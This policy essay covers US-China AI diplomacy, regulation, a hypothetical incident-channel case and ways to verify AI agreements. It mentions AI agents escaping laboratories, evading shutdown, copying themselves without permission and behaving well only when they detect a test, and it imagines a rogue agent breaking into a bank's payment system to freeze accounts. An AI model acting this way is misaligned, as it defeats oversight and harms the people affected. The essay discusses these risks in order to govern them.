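The EU has the strongest law on severe AI risks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These duties also apply to Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe, so Alibaba could face stricter rules on weapons risks in the EU than in China. Despite the law,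 Europe's leading developer is not yet especially cautious.

The United States has nearly the reverse combination, with the best company practice but little federal law. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, which Asia Society calls voluntary, contested and incomplete. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The federal government has stopped a model's release, but it used export controls, which Congress wrote for a different purpose.

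By these standards, China regulates AI more than the United States does, but not on the dangers that Xi described in July. The Trump administration is arguably more consistent, since it promises little regulation abroad and imposes little at home, but that doesn't make its approach safer. China could close much of the gap between its statements and its rules without waiting for a general AI law. TC260 could add tests to the filing standard that check whether a model helps with biological weapons or evades shutdown, and the CAC could refuse to register services whose models fail.

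## Can China and the United States reach an agreement and keep it?

In three years of talks, China and the United States have put one clear rule about AI in writing, which is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, but have published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Main public record |
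|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks | Both governments' accounts |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Both governments' accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to start a new dialogue | China's foreign ministry |
| New York, September 2026 | AI dialogue within trade talks | China's commerce ministry |
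| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' accounts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | A television interview with Scott Bessent |

### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

On 15 November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials held the first round in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Washington called it "candid and constructive", and Beijing described it in similarly polite terms, but the meeting produced no joint statement and no project.

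The delegations wanted different things. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese side wanted Washington to reverse its limits on technology exports, and proposed joint research and development. American officials were unlikely to accept either, because the technology could have military uses. The American side wanted to discuss risks, including China's misuse of AI.

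Each government also sent officials who suited its purpose. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with the CAC and the science and industry ministries in supporting roles. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, with officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did, while Washington saw them as a way to manage particular dangers. A courteous meeting with no technical results could therefore serve Beijing's purpose but not Washington's.

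The governments later agreed to a second round, but Biden left office before it took place. The Trump administration was lukewarm about reviving the talks, and most of its dealings with Beijing over AI were about chips.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders formally agreed that AI alone should not decide on a nuclear strike.

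It is hard to tell whether the two countries have kept to this understanding, because there are no inspections and nobody outside a nuclear command system can see how much its software does. The understanding is also not a treaty but a statement by two presidents, one of whom has left office. It has probably lasted because each government has its own reasons to fear a machine that could start a nuclear war.

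### Beijing, New York and Washington

Beijing announced the next attempt on 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump's visit, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet announced one, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both discussed the subject on American television. Bessent wanted a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump wanted "some guardrails" but thought it was hard to add them "when we are competing with each other".

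Progress over the summer was slow. Stan pointed out on 19 September that the two sides had signed nothing in May (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). The next day, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

China and the United States discussed AI in New York during the eighth round of their trade talks. CCTV News reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the discussion, which China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The ministry said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The arrangement gives the AI talks two senior negotiators who meet often and can reach their leaders quickly. But they were also bargaining over tariffs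 and investment, and several American analysts had wanted to keep AI safety separate from trade so that neither side could exchange one for the other.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

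| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials had probably agreed on the wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the State Council kept "AI". The difference is mostly cosmetic because Trump uses his term for AI in general, though it could cause trouble if an official argued that a failure in an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident". The deadlines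 also differ, and a meeting in October would have met only the American one.

Neither government promised to test its models or limit what its companies build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

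The leaders disagreed more in their public remarks than in their texts. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs on it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that American officials were discussing the same guardrails that Trump was rejecting in public.

On 28 September Guo said China was ready to continue the dialogue and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. The White House's passage on AI does not mention the UN. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. The foreign ministry had led China's delegation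 in 2024, so Mao's answer suggests that the trade team had taken over.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have gone well beyond the September texts.

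Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Thorbecke reports that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and that China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The same day, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

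The most important claim about Shenzhen came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

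Bessent also described the understanding in two ways that don't quite match. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If a general ordered an attack by 200 drones that chose their own targets, it would satisfy the rule about major actions because a human was involved in launching it, but it would break the rule about any military decision because nobody approved the individual targets. Human "involvement" is also weaker than the human "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons.

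Bessent may have described a real understanding that the governments preferred not to publish, or he may have made a friendly conversation sound more definite than it was. Xi's phrase about human control fits either explanation. Until both governments publish the same sentence, as they did in 2024, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as a sign of interest.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Reports on Shenzhen cover the leaders' conversation about AI but mention no separate session of the dialogue, and by early December there was no public account of one. The governments could count the summit itself as the exchange, but in that case the experts who would have to compare safety tests may not have met at all.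 Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Chips, distillation and Trump's doubts about rules

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

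On the day of the new restrictions, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. Mao criticised closed and exclusive groups but said the two governments were still in contact about the summit, China News Service reported. Xi met Trump despite the restrictions, so China does not treat every new restriction as a reason to stop talking. Restrictions can still make the talks less useful, as they did in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation devoted much of its remarks to complaining about them.

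The other big technology dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. On 8 September, 12 days before the New York talks, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", TNW reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

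The accusation makes joint safety testing harder. Testers who want to know whether a model would help someone make a pathogen have to ask it many questions and record the answers, and distillation begins in much the same way. An American company that suspects Chinese developers of copying its model will be reluctant to give a Chinese institute that kind of access. The two sides could limit the number of questions or have each country test only its own models, but then each would learn less about the other's models.

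Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% early in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A smaller lead gives Washington more reason to protect its methods. It is also a good reason to talk, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could now do nearly as much damage as one in California.

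Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which limits what his negotiators can offer. Modest agreements with China are still possible, since he approved the dialogue and the incident channel that same week. But if the United States won't restrict its own companies, it can hardly expect Beijing to restrict Chinese ones. American officials have also differed on chips. Bessent had openly mentioned that the Treasury and the Commerce Department disagreed over restrictions, though he played this down after Shenzhen.

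### Tse's five proposals, three years later

In 2023, a week after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, Brian Tse of Concordia AI wrote in Global Times, proposing five areas for cooperation. They are a useful checklist because Tse proposed them before anyone knew which would be difficult.

| Tse's proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular channels for policymakers, developers and experts | Partly in place, for governments only |
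| Joint investment in safety research | No government programme announced |
| Agreed "bottom lines" for frontier AI | One in writing, on nuclear weapons |
| Exchange of lessons on regulation | Promised, with no published results |
| Common standards | No joint US–China work announced |

Tse's best prediction was about bottom lines, such as a joint commitment to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and require a human decision first. Biden and Xi affirmed something close to this a year later. The two governments have not published a second bottom line. A natural candidate would be one on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, since Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on it unofficially.

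Tse wanted regular channels to include leading developers, because a few companies in the two countries hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Neither government has announced a formal role for them. American technology executives were expected at Xi's state dinner in September, but a single dinner does not give companies a regular way to report safety incidents. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan said a good result for the November round would be to turn the talks into "a structured ongoing dialogue".

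Joint research has made the least progress, although China proposed joint AI projects in Geneva. Tse cited a proposal by more than 20 scientists that governments and companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. China and the United States could each do this without sharing a laboratory. They could then compare findings on problems Sheehan mentioned at Brookings, such as how to build test environments that a model cannot escape, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

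Tse was too optimistic about regulation. He noticed similarities between a Chinese expert draft of a national AI law and a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for an American oversight body, licences and incident reports. Neither had become law by December 2026, so officials have fewer rules on severe risks to compare than he might have hoped.

The gap in standards may be the easiest to fill. Tse suggested that China's TC260, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and international engineering bodies work together against deceptive AI-generated content. China already requires AI-generated content to carry labels and hidden metadata. If American platforms could read that metadata, they could more easily spot fake videos made with Chinese apps. Neither country would have to reveal anything about its most powerful models.

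### An attack on a bank

The incident channel is the most practical result of the Washington summit, but the two governments still have much to settle. For example, at 6 p.m. on a Friday in December, which is 7 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, an AI agent could break into a New York bank's payment system and start freezing customers' accounts. The agent could be running on a Chinese open-weight model, on servers that somebody has rented in Singapore.

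American officials first have to decide whether the channel covers this kind of incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to give the other a "prompt" warning when one of its own models causes a serious incident. The bank's trouble is serious, and a Chinese company built the model, but the company no longer controls this copy and may not know it exists. Beijing can't warn Washington about an attack it hasn't noticed, so the channel will help only if Washington can also use it to ask questions, such as whether a Chinese laboratory has lost control of an agent.

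They then need someone to call. A duty officer at China's foreign ministry could take a message but probably could not say whether an agent had escaped from a laboratory. An expert at the CAC might be able to find out but would need permission to tell the Americans. Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, and calls on older hotlines have gone unanswered in a crisis.

A sensible rule might require the other side to acknowledge a message within 30 minutes and give a first factual answer within six hours. An attack on payments can spread to other banks in minutes, but a ministry may need hours to question several companies on a Saturday. The acknowledgement alone would be useful, because the side that asked could take silence as a sign of guilt.

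Proving who was behind an attack is the hardest part. Washington might send Beijing the agent's commands, the addresses of the servers and a digital fingerprint of the model. The fingerprint could show which model the attackers used, but not who they were. American intelligence agencies may know more but withhold it to avoid revealing how they got it. China would have similar worries about its own networks. American officials have already accused Chinese-linked groups such as Volt Typhoon of planting malware in power and water systems, so many in Washington would doubt a Chinese denial even if it were true.

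| What the channel needs | What is public |
|---|---|
| Trigger: which incidents count | "Serious incidents", without a definition |
| Contact: who answers | Nothing |
| Deadline: how soon to warn or reply | "Prompt", without a number of hours |
| Proof: what information to send | Nothing |

If the victim were a bank in Shanghai and the agent ran on a closed American model, Beijing might get answers sooner. The American developer would have records of the account and could shut it down. No company holds such records for an open-weight model that someone runs on rented servers. China's success with open models therefore makes it harder for Beijing to answer the questions Washington is likely to ask through the channel.

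Some people in China want to settle these details. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, reports that a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said there had been very little time in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November. It asks which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side fails to report. It recommends agreeing first on what counts as a major risk.

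Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes a smaller first step, "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few incidents of concern, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate detailed duties. This would give officials some practice at working together. In the bank's case, though, a fixed contact and a deadline would matter on the first night, and the two governments could agree on both without a treaty.

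### What outsiders could check

If the two countries ever went beyond dialogue and agreed to limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs or a ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models, each would want to know that the other was not cheating.

Chips are the best place to start verifying an agreement, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones and a large AI project needs tens of thousands. The two countries could register each chip when it leaves the factory and let inspectors check a random sample later. But export controls make such a register harder to agree on, because China would have to reveal how many restricted chips its companies had bought through smugglers, and Washington could use the figures to close the loopholes. A workable register might need an amnesty for chips already in China, which American supporters of the controls would dislike.

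Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips can draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. But the images don't show whether the chips are being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or predict the weather. The user may also be in another country, which is why Washington extended its controls to rented computing power.

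To find out about training, inspectors would need records from inside the building. They could start with simple arithmetic. If 100,000 chips run for a 30-day month, they provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator can show that 60 million went to serving customers. That leaves 12 million to explain. If each chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the unexplained hours are enough for

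12,000,000 × 3,600 × 400,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks, but below the largest training runs today. Inspectors could ask the operator for copies of the model saved at different points in training, then repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the results match. This would provide strong evidence but expose some of the company's most valuable secrets. Cai Cuihong has ruled out intrusive audits of weights and training data, and American companies would be just as unwilling to show theirs to Chinese officials.

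Tests of finished models would reveal less of a company's technology. Inspectors could question a model without seeing its weights, for example to measure how much it helps with making a biological weapon. They would also have to check that the model they tested was the one in use. A digital fingerprint can confirm this for a copy they can access, but not for a second model in another building. A model may also behave well only because it has recognised the test.

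Some commitments are nearly impossible to verify. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so nobody can prove that a laboratory has deleted every copy. Developers can hide small training runs among ordinary business computing, and these runs become more dangerous as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Military software may be the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval could attack without it after a software update that changes nothing visible. The understanding Bessent described is therefore the kind of agreement that is hardest to verify.

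McGuire's claim that no limit on Chinese AI could be verified is too strong for the largest data centres, at least if Beijing allowed inspections. It is much more convincing for small models and weapons.

### What arms control suggests

Some earlier agreements worked because negotiators limited them to what each side could see. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could do the same by covering only very large data centres, though it would miss some dangerous work, as the 1963 treaty did.

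Inspections later became possible. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors could measure crates leaving the factory without studying the design of the missiles inside. AI inspectors would need a similar way to measure computing work without learning how a company trains its models. Researchers have proposed several methods, but no rival governments have used one. Even when inspectors or intelligence agencies detect a violation, the violator may not stop. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. Russia did not stop, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

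Biological weapons are a worrying precedent because they resemble AI. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and it can fit in a small building. The 1972 convention banning these weapons did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it.

The nearest precedent between China and the United States is the September 2015 agreement in which Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Analysts still disagree about whether the promise caused the decline or Chinese hackers became more careful. Without an agreed way to identify an attacker, the two governments could not settle the question,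 and they would have the same difficulty with the agent in the New York bank.

Experts also disagree about whether arms control is the right model. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that it was not. He argued that the two countries see the risks too differently and lack the data such negotiations need, so standards and guidelines are more realistic. China-US Focus warned in 2024 that even matching statements by the two governments would be difficult to verify and enforce.

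China has accepted foreign inspectors before. It has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, including at ordinary chemical plants. The United States and nearly all other countries accept the same inspections, which made them easier for Beijing to agree to than a demand from Washington alone. Chemical weapons inspectors look for substances that a laboratory can identify from a sample. For AI, governments would first have to agree on which test results show that a model is too dangerous, and China and the United States have not published even a shared definition of a serious incident.
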